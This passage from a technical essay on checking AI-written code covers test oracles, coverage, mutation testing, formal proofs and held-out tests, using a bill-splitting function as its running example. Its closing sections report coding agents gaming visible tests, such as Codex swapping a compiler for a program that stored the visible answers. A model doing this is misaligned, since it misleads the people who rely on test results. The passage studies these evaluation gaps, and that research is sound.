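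For each problem, a coding agent received the problem statement and one accepted human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs that might expose faulty programs. It saw neither AtCoder's tests nor the programs under audit. The researchers ran the accepted programs on these inputs and checked the failures in three ways:

1. Eight accepted human solutions, all with different code, ran on the same input, and the answer that most of them gave became the expected answer.
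2. If the answer was in dispute, a brute-force program settled it. Such a program simply tries every possibility, which is too slow for a contest but easy to get right.
3. A validator, which a language model had written from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was legal. If a problem promises a network without loops, for example, a program that fails on a network with a loop has done nothing wrong.

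With inputs from OpenAI's Codex, 729 accepted programs failed repeatably. The researchers then compared the expected answers with the outputs of a larger sample of accepted programs. They withdrew 125 flags because most of the sample agreed with the flagged program. Of these, 123 came from a single problem, on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with the majority. Another 15 flags were only rounding differences. That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited. One of them looks for repeats in a string and returns 0 for `aa`, where the right answer is 1.

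About one in six of the repeatable failures came from a wrong oracle, even though that oracle was a vote among eight accepted programs. A single reference solution would have confirmed only 92.5% of the 589 findings, presumably because an accepted solution sometimes shares the fault. Three solutions would have confirmed them all.

The researchers repeated the audit with inputs from four other agents, and the five together exposed 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. The legality check mattered even more here, removing 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 that remained. None of the removed programs were Codex findings. Some of the 1,094 may still be wrong, since nobody looked for legal inputs on which they fail. One of the researchers checked 203 of the 906 by hand and overturned none.

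The researchers also had a model write new solutions to the problems and used them to retest the 589 findings. On one problem, the new solution relied on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty programs, so it took a brute-force program to show that the original finding was right.

The audit covered at most the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, so 2.9% isn't an error rate for AtCoder as a whole. It also doesn't show that AtCoder's tests are poor. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, its own tests caught 93.6% of the faults in question, slightly more than any of the agents' suites.

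Most software projects can't copy this method directly. Contest problems come with many accepted solutions, and the audit used only problems with one right output for each input. A new function such as `allocate` has no accepted solutions whose outputs could be put to a vote. A team could ask several AI models to write solutions, but Xie and colleagues found that a vote among those can be wrong too. On recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site, they compared 1,795 expected answers from human solutions with the votes of AI-written ones. The AI solutions outvoted the human answer 15 times and were wrong every time. Thirteen of these cases came from one problem, so such a vote can be almost always right overall and still fail repeatedly on one specification.

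### Four gaps between what people want and what runs

Even a perfect oracle only compares the program with its specification. Sion and April describe a longer chain, from what people want to what happens in production, and name four gaps in it.

| Gap | Between | Example with the bill splitter | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | Ties go to the earlier person, so the same friend pays the extra cent every time | People check and approve the specification |
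| Conformance | The specification and the program | Someone who paid 34 cents gets a refund of 33 | Tests or proofs based on the specification |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | A program that always returns `[34, 33, 33]` passes the equal-split test | Keeping the acceptance tests from the builder |
| Model | The assumed environment and production | Another service sends 10.50 dollars instead of 1050 cents, and the program crashes | Evidence from production, which people use to correct the assumptions |

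In their notation, *R* is what people require, *S* the specification, *W* the assumptions about the environment and *P* the program. Development has succeeded if *S* and *W* together imply *R*, and *P* satisfies *S*. Tests derived from *S* can show that *P* doesn't satisfy it, but not that *S* leaves out something people wanted or that *W* is false in production.

Testing can therefore narrow only the conformance gap, and it can't fully close it because a suite tries a limited number of inputs. Holding tests out addresses the evaluation gap because the builder can't see them, but these tests still depend on a correct oracle.

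### Proof as the limiting case

A proof can cover every input. Someone states a property in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A small program, the proof checker, then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the agent.

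For `allocate`, it takes only a few lines to prove that the parts sum to the total:

1. Rounding a share down removes less than one cent.
2. With *n* people, the removed fractions therefore add up to less than *n* cents. Their sum is the number of leftover cents, which the program stores in `left`.
3. So `left` is a whole number between 0 and *n* − 1, and the loop can give out all of it, one cent per person.

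This holds for every whole-number total, positive or negative, and for all whole-number weights that don't sum to zero, which is more inputs than any test suite could try. Yet the program proved to have this property is the same one that gets refunds wrong. The proof also applies to the version that gives leftover cents to the people at the start of the list, because it doesn't cover who gets them.

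An attempt to prove the fourth requirement would fail, since the refund of 100 cents is a counterexample. Stating the requirements formally would also force someone to decide what "cut to whole cents" means. If it means rounding down, no program can satisfy both the second and fourth requirements. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that formal methods are good at finding bugs partly because people and models have to spell out their assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the refund example supports their point.

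Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run code on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic expressed the tests' expected outcomes as formal properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

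EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test calls into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

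Most of this work still uses the same oracle as fuzz tests, which is roughly whether the program crashed. A library could be proved never to crash and still return the wrong output for every input. Anthropic's project went further with zlib, a compression library, and proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format. Such a proof depends on the standard just as a hand-written expected value depends on the specification.

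The proofs also assume that each program is single-threaded and has a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor. They don't cover faults that involve several threads, code loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. In Sion and April's terms, these faults belong to the model gap.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that has proofs in Lean, another proof system. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The application code itself produced no memory errors in 105 million executions, as quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). This is good evidence for the proofs, but users of the program would still have been exposed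 to the overflow.

Some proofs are about a model of the code, not the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude write formal models of one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that this doesn't show the remaining code is correct. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, similarly explains that a correct design written in TLA+, a language for describing the design of a system, doesn't guarantee correct code.

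Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used this approach to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that the proof checker uses without checking them, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. Nobody has to read the proof, but a mistake in those 26,000 lines could mean that a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

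Such mistakes do happen. Gunton reviewed a formal verification of the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual processor, and described gaps that were found only after the companies involved had announced the project. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" software. A team that accepts an agent's code because it comes with a proof should therefore record the proven property, the permitted inputs and the assumed environment, and have someone other than the agent approve all three.

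## How much a suite tests: code coverage, requirement coverage and mutation score

A test suite can accept wrong code even when every test expects the right answer, if no test reaches the faulty part. A team doesn't know which faults its suite would miss, so it can't count them, but it can measure how much of the code the tests run, how much of the specification they check, and how many planted faults they catch.

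### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that run. Branch coverage (or decision coverage) is the share of decision outcomes that occur, such as an `if` being true or false, or a loop repeating or stopping.

Condition coverage matters for decisions that have several parts. Suppose `allocate` began by rejecting bills that nobody can split:

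```python
if len(weights) == 0 or sum(weights) == 0:
    raise ValueError
```

A test with an empty list and a test with an ordinary bill cover both outcomes of this `if`. But Python skips the second condition when the first is true, so it evaluates `sum(weights) == 0` only for the ordinary bill, where it is false. The tests produce three of the four possible condition results, so condition coverage is 75%. A test with weights `[0, 0]` would produce the fourth. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter and also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) that US aviation rules require it for the most critical aircraft software.

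The original `allocate` has no such compound decisions. The test that splits 100 cents by `[1, 1, 1]` runs all seven statements in the function's body and covers both outcomes of the loop, which hands out one cent and then stops. So this test alone gives `allocate` full statement and branch coverage.

Suppose an agent leaves out the minus sign in the sort key, so the program gives the leftover cents to the people with the smallest remainders. On the equal split all remainders are the same, so it still returns `[34, 33, 33]` and passes with full coverage. On weights `[1, 2, 4]` it would return `[14, 28, 58]` instead of `[14, 29, 57]`.

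A test that called `allocate` and ignored the result would have the same coverage, because coverage only measures which code ran. An agent asked to raise coverage can therefore do so with tests that check almost nothing. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. `allocate` gets some refunds wrong because it has no separate handling for them, and a coverage tool can only report on lines that exist.

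### Requirement coverage

Requirement coverage is the share of the specification's requirements that at least one test checks. The equal-split test checks that the parts sum to the total and that ties go to the earlier person, so it covers the first two of the four requirements on `allocate`, or 50%. No test covers the two requirements on refunds, where the program is wrong. Requirement coverage shows this gap even though code coverage is 100%.

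The figure depends on how finely someone divides the specification. The second requirement contains two rules, one for the largest remainders and one for ties, and the equal split tests only the rule for ties. If the rules count separately, the test covers two of five requirements, or 40%. The program with the missing minus sign breaks the largest-remainder rule, which the finer count shows is untested.

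Sion and April propose dividing requirements this way before anyone writes code, in a document they call a Verification Contract. One example is the requirement that users can read only their own documents, which the contract divides into four guarantees. One of these is that no request returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. A person approves the contract, and the final report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report gives no overall score, because nobody has established how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. Their experiment gave the verifying agents the plain specification, so it didn't test whether these contracts help.

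Someone also has to judge which test checks which requirement, whereas a tool can count covered statements. If the agent that wrote the tests makes that judgement, it could easily credit them with checking more than they do.

### Combinations of inputs

Some faults appear only when several circumstances coincide. A bill can be a charge or a refund, the weights can be equal or unequal, and the total can divide evenly or leave spare cents. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of choices occurs together in at least one test. Four tests are enough for `allocate`:

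| Total | Weights | Kind of bill | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | `[1, 1, 1]` | Charge, equal weights, spare cents | `[34, 33, 33]` |
| 98 | `[1, 2, 4]` | Charge, unequal weights, divides evenly | `[14, 28, 56]` |
| −99 | `[1, 1, 1]` | Refund, equal weights, divides evenly | `[-33, -33, -33]` |
| −100 | `[1, 2, 4]` | Refund, unequal weights, spare cents | `[-14, -29, -57]` |

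All four answers are right, and the last one refunds each person exactly what they would have paid for a charge of 100 cents. The program still has its refund fault, but among these eight combinations it appears only for a refund with equal weights and spare cents, because the program then breaks the tie in favour of the wrong person. A different set of four tests with the same pairwise coverage would include that case and catch the fault.

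For `allocate`, a team should test all eight combinations. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations, but six tests can achieve pairwise coverage. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) that AI-written suites often omit combinations altogether.

### Mutation score

Mutation testing measures a suite by running it on programs that are wrong on purpose. A tool makes many copies of a program and changes one small thing in each, for example by deleting a line or replacing `<` with `<=`. These copies are mutants. If any test fails on a mutant, the suite kills it, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is

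mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test could ever kill it. Here are four mutants of `allocate` and their results on two tests:

| Mutant | Change | 100 by `[1, 1, 1]`, expected `[34, 33, 33]` | 100 by `[1, 2]`, expected `[33, 67]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Deletes the loop that hands out spare cents | `[33, 33, 33]`, killed | `[33, 66]`, killed |
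| M2 | Reverses the tie-break | `[33, 33, 34]`, killed | `[33, 67]`, survives |
| M3 | Reverses the sort by remainder | `[34, 33, 33]`, survives | `[34, 66]`, killed |
| M4 | Drops the explicit tie-break | `[34, 33, 33]`, survives | `[33, 67]`, survives |

M4 is equivalent. Python's sort is stable, so it keeps tied items in their original order, and `allocate` starts with the people in list order. The explicit tie-break thus changes nothing. In a language without a stable sort, the same edit could be a real fault.

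The equal split alone kills two of the three faulty mutants, for a score of 67%. M3, the program with the missing minus sign, survives, which suggests which test to add. With the second test, the score rises to 100%.

The mutation score also depends on the oracle. Suppose the tests checked only that the parts sum to the total. M1 would fail because it loses a cent. M2 and M3 would pass on every bill because they assign cents to the wrong people but lose none. The score would stay at 33% however many bills the suite tried, even though code coverage would be 100%.

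Equivalent mutants make the score harder to use. No algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, and people who inspect the surviving mutants can misjudge them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites research that found between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. If 20% are equivalent and nobody removes them from the count, even a perfect suite scores only 80% and would fail a 90% threshold.

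Mutants also overlap. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses mutant kills to measure improvement in AI-written tests and lists this overlap as a limitation. Suppose a tool produced nine more mutants of `allocate` that are as easy to kill as M1, such as one that always returns an empty list. The equal split would still miss M3, but it would kill 11 of 12 faulty mutants, raising its score from 67% to 92% without making it any better at finding faults.

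A mutation tool can only alter existing code. With both tests from the table, `allocate` has full statement and branch coverage and a perfect score on these mutants, but it still gets refunds wrong.

### The dispute over coverage and suite size

Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if suites with higher coverage always kill more mutants and 0 if the two are unrelated.

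When suites of all sizes were compared together, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a bigger suite runs more code and kills more mutants because it has more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage were barely better at predicting mutation score, since they ranked the suites in almost the same order as statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but shouldn't be a target.

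Their treatment of equivalent mutants is a weak point. They assumed that any mutant the full set of developer tests missed was equivalent, so they excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants. Some of those were probably real faults that were hard to catch.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the test suites of about 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than stricter coverage measures did. Taking suite size into account didn't improve the prediction. Their question was closer to that of a developer who, as is usual, has one suite and wants to know whether it is good. Inozemtseva and Holmes caution that size may have appeared irrelevant only because it rises and falls with coverage.

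Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggested that mutation score might be a good substitute for coverage. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), by a researcher in mutation analysis, expresses concern about how online discussions took up this idea. Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment couldn't have tested it, because they used mutants to measure effectiveness. Researchers needed real faults to find out whether mutation score is better than coverage.

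### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took tests that passed on the faulty code and added the developers' test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the added test should also kill a mutant that the other tests had missed.

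This happened for 73% of the faults. Mutation score was also more sensitive than coverage. It rose in 75% of the before-and-after comparisons, while statement coverage rose in 46%. Where the new test ran no additional statements, the mutation score still rose 59% of the time. But in those cases the new test killed only about two extra mutants on average, which would hardly change the score of a program with thousands of mutants.

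For the other 27% of faults, the added test killed no new mutants. Better mutation rules, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function, could represent some of these faults. But 63 faults, nearly 18% of the total, had no obvious corresponding mutant. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero, which can go wrong when the product doesn't fit the computer's number format. In 37 of the 63 cases, the algorithm was wrong or too simple. An agent that misreads a specification could easily make this kind of mistake, so a high mutation score may be a poor guide to some of the most important faults in unattended agents' code.

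Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for suite size. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) controlled for size, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 across suites of different sizes, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size.

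They also measured how closely each mutant resembled the real fault, by dividing the number of tests that fail on both by the square root of the product of the two failure counts. If four tests fail on the fault, nine fail on the mutant and three fail on both, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. For half of the faults, the most similar mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9. But fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real fault, so the mutation score mostly counted irrelevant mutants.

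Despite the weak correlations, the suites with the highest mutation scores found more faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% with random suites of the same size. The difference in detection was statistically significant for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, detection improved by an average of 11% in Java and 46% in C.

### Was suite size the wrong thing to control for?

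In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing random suites of equal size gives misleading results. The group included Gopinath, Holmes and Just, whose earlier papers were on different sides of the dispute.

Part of their argument is statistical. A suite either catches a fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a score and a yes-or-no result can't reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share *p* of the suites catch the fault, the highest possible correlation is

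*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. One fault had a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 exposed it. A random suite with 10% of the pool catches this fault 91% of the time, so the maximum is 0.56. The correlation that Chen and colleagues observed was 0.31, which looks weak on a scale that ends at 1 but is more than half of what was possible.

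They also object that developers write tests to cover some behaviour or expose a bug, not to reach a fixed number such as 100, and the suite grows as a result. Better coverage may therefore lead to both a larger suite and more detected faults. If so, comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit the researchers want to measure.

Chen and colleagues instead simulated how a team might build a suite. For each of the 231 Java faults, they drew developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it covered new code or, in a separate run, killed a new mutant. They repeated this 100 times per fault. At equal sizes, both kinds of suite were better than random ones, and suites built for coverage were at least as good as those built to kill mutants until they had covered everything the available tests could reach. After that point, only mutants could guide the choice of further tests.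 The best approach was to build for coverage first and then switch to mutants.

For a team deciding which tests to write, this is more useful than a correlation, but it doesn't provide a score above which a suite is good enough to accept code that nobody reads. All these studies used faults that developers had found and fixed, mostly in Java, and an agent's faults may be different.

### Mutation testing in companies

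Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. If a suite runs in one minute, running it on 1,000 mutants takes almost 17 hours, unless the team uses many machines or runs only selected tests on each mutant. It also takes people's time, because many surviving mutants aren't worth killing. A mutant might only change the wording of a log message, and a test for that would be a nuisance. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* estimates how much effort such unproductive mutants take and suggests that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable. Chen and colleagues say that Google uses something close to the order they prefer, which is coverage first and mutants second.

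Meta has reduced the number of mutants by generating only those that represent a particular worry. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe ACH, a system that they used to protect Meta's apps against privacy faults. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a class (a unit of code), its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy bug. It writes a version of the class with a similar bug.
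2. The system keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes the existing tests, which means that those tests would miss the bug.
3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and the system discards it if so.
4. The model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. The system runs it to check that it does so consistently.

From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 (49%) ran no new lines, so a rule that kept only tests with additional coverage would have discarded them, although each caught a fault that the existing tests missed.

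Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They judged only 36% to be definitely or possibly relevant to privacy, but often accepted the others because they covered an awkward case or untested code. The acceptance rate varied between teams, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, so the rate partly reflects each team's preferences.

The check for equivalence initially caught only 47% of equivalent mutants. Many of those it missed differed from the original code only by a comment describing a bug, which the model accepted as true. When Foster and colleagues removed such comments and discarded identical copies, the check caught 96% of equivalent mutants, and 95% of the mutants it labeled equivalent were. Most of the remaining mutants were easy to classify, so they don't credit the model with great skill.

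Because ACH uses the current code as its reference, a test it wrote for `allocate` could expect the faulty refund behaviour. This risk is reasonable for Meta, which wanted to stop future changes from breaking code already in use. For new code from an unattended agent, the expected results have to come from a source other than the code being tested.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a later Meta system that uses mutants to generate tests for risky changes, looking for faults before the changes reach production. When a test reveals that a change has altered the software's behaviour, an engineer says whether that was intended. Automatic filters cut the number of cases that people had to review by 70%, and the system has kept severe bugs out of production. The engineer's answer is the oracle, so if no engineer is available, something else, such as the specification,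 has to determine which changes in behaviour are right.

### Mutants from language models

Language models can produce mutants that reflect a misunderstanding of the task, which traditional tools can't do because they follow fixed rules. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) compares model-generated mutants with 1,991 real Java bugs. It measures whether the tests that expose a bug also kill its mutants, what share of the mutants are linked to real bugs in this way, and how similar the mutants and bugs are by the formula that Papadakis and colleagues used. These are better criteria than the number of mutants, because a model can generate as many as anyone likes.

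*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examines the 65 model-written mutants that survived extended test suites for programs from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Only 9 were equivalent to the original programs. Another 49 had serious faults in edge cases. For example, one problem is to count how often a string occurs in a longer one, and no test used an empty string. The other 7 differed from the originals only where the problem was unclear, such as which value to keep when merging dictionaries that share a key.

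Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every surviving mutant was equivalent. The same assumption would have been wrong for 56 of the 65 survivors in the study. The 2014 mutants came from fixed rules, so this result doesn't show how wrong the assumption was then. But a team that uses a model to generate mutants should inspect the survivors before excluding them. The 7 unclear cases also show where someone should clarify the specification before an agent starts work.

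### What coverage is good for

Low coverage proves that a suite leaves code untested. At 60% statement coverage, the other 40% of statements could contain any fault and every test would still pass. Coverage is also easy to measure, and the report lists the exact lines that no test ran. High coverage proves much less, since testing one equal split was enough to cover `allocate` fully.

Coverage has another use when the suite is fixed and an agent writes the code. The team can measure it again on every submission to find code that the tests never ran. Suppose an agent adds an exception that makes the first person pay the whole bill if it exceeds 1,000 dollars:

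```python
if total > 100000:
    return [total] + [0] * (len(weights) - 1)
```

The two tests in the mutation table still pass because they split only 100 cents. But they now run only 8 of the function's 9 statements, so coverage drops from 100% to 89%, and the coverage report marks the line that nobody asked for. An acceptance rule could hold such a change until a test covers the line or a person reads it.

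This works only if the exception has its own statement. If the agent instead changed the line that calculates the spare cents to `left = 0 if total > 100000 else total - sum(base)`, large bills would lose their spare cents, but statement coverage would stay at 100%. Mutation testing could still expose the problem, because a mutant that replaced the 0 with a 1 would survive both tests.

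## Tests the agent never sees

Code coverage and mutation score measure a test suite, but how strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct also depends on whether the agent could run the tests while it worked. An agent with that access usually keeps changing the code until every test passes, so almost everything it submits passes, including incorrect programs.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, and 50 are right at the first attempt. All 50 pass the visible tests, but so do 10 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the passing programs are right. The agent then repairs the other 40 until they pass too. If half of the repairs remove the fault and half only satisfy the tests, all 100 programs now pass and 70 are right. The agent has produced more correct programs, but a pass is now weaker evidence that a program is right, because the share of passing programs that are right has fallen from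 83% to 70%.

Sion and April explain this by comparing the tests to a reward. The agent's loop ends when the visible tests pass. Far more programs pass those tests than meet the specification, and nothing in the loop favours the programs that meet it.

Held-out tests avoid this problem because the agent can't work towards them. The evaluation gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests of the same specification. Sion and April define the pass rate as the share of programs that pass every test in a suite, while others use the share of tests that a program passes. If ten programs each pass all the visible tests and nine out of ten held-out tests, the gap is 100 points by the first method and 10 points by the second.

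When only held-out tests reveal a fault, the agent has no failing test to prompt a repair. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the held-out ones. In one setup, the model wrote 55 programs that all passed the visible tests, so it revised none of them. Five were faulty, and more rounds of repair wouldn't have helped.

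### Charging and refunding the same bill

Suppose the visible tests for `allocate` check charges and refunds separately. Splitting 100 cents by `[1, 1, 1]` must give `[34, 33, 33]`, splitting it by `[1, 2, 4]` must give `[14, 29, 57]`, and the shares of a 100-cent refund must sum to −100. The program passes all three tests.

A held-out test can check the requirement on full refunds by charging a bill, refunding it and adding the two lists, which should leave zero for everyone. Here are four such tests:

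| Bill | Charge | Refund | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by `[1, 1, 1]` | `[34, 33, 33]` | `[-33, -33, -34]` | `[1, 0, -1]` |
| 101 by `[1, 1, 1]` | `[34, 34, 33]` | `[-33, -34, -34]` | `[1, 0, -1]` |
| 98 by `[1, 2, 4]` | `[14, 28, 56]` | `[-14, -28, -56]` | `[0, 0, 0]` |
| 100 by `[1, 2, 4]` | `[14, 29, 57]` | `[-14, -29, -57]` | `[0, 0, 0]` |

On the first two bills, the first person loses a cent and the third gains one. Each charge and each refund still sums to the right total, so a test that checks only one of them can miss the fault. The held-out tests only use two features together, as the specification says customers will, so they add no new requirement.

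The program passes 100% of the visible tests and 50% of the held-out ones, a gap of 50 points. The gap depends on which bills the test writer chose. It would be zero with only the last two bills and 100 points with only the first two. A single failure is enough to reject the program.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and a reference program that passes every test, so every task is known to be solvable.

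The agents could see 1,779 tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The 2,783 held-out tests combine features, for example by joining two tables and then grouping the result. The agents could read in the specification that users will combine features like this.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with the coding agents OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several models. Nearly all setups scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower than its visible score, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

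Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. This trend describes the bad runs rather than typical ones, and size is a rough predictor even of the bad runs (R² = 0.21, about a fifth of the variation). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

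Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, so a team that compared models by those tests alone could switch to a cheaper one and see no change in its results while the software got worse.

These experiments used models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but newer models also score lower on tests they can't see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen recent models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents had than on held-out cases, across the 21 tasks where this comparison was possible. One in seven attempts at software tasks passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the held-out ones.

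The gap averaged 10.6 points when the held-out and visible cases came from the same source, and it was at most 3.1 points on five of those nine tasks. It averaged 23.8 points when the held-out cases were designed to differ, although two tasks with very large gaps account for much of that average. The agents predicted a gap of only 5.5 points overall. Telling them to check their work more carefully didn't improve their scores, probably because they checked it against the same cases as before.

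A gap isn't inevitable, especially on small tasks, and Sion and April found none with a strong builder.

### Cheating or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between scores on the visible and held-out tests a "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. They argue that a gap must come from gaming the visible tests, because the held-out tests add no requirements and a program that meets the specification would pass both suites.

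The last step doesn't follow, because an agent could make an honest attempt at a database and get each feature working alone, but fail to make them work together. The program would then have a gap because it is unfinished.

Some agents clearly cheated. In one run, Codex replaced a C compiler with a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. It scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the cheating resulted partly from how the researchers' system chose between versions.

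But Zhao and colleagues found few such deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. A more common problem was that features didn't share information. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this kind of failure isn't deliberate.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision for a different project, whose developers had never used SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the compiler project's own test suite contained only valid ones. The gap therefore reflects differences in what SpecBench's two suites check, rather than an agent gaming the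 visible one.

Another experiment gave agents some of the combined tests. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, the gap should have closed. On one database task it fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Agents apparently found some combinations hard to get right even when they could see the tests.

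Other benchmarks also suggest that cheating explains only part of the gap. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 attempts and found that 1.3% tried to exploit the task or its grader, far too few to explain an average gap of 18 points. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other AI agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on held-out ones. At least one had hard-coded its two visible cases. But across the traced runs that built an agent from scratch, most failures of basic validity on held-out cases were crashes or timeouts, which look more like unfinished work than cheating.

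Isolating cheating requires a different benchmark design. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the specification, so a program that follows the specification can't pass them all.

The evaluation gap is therefore better understood as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the reason. A program that charges people wrongly, for example, should be rejected whether the agent cheated or overlooked a case, but the reason affects what to do next. An agent that cheats may need to be given less access or replaced with another model, while one that left work unfinished may only need to be told what is missing.

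An acceptance rule should use the held-out score rather than the gap between the visible and held-out scores. A program that does nothing scores zero on both suites, so it has no gap even though it fails every test.

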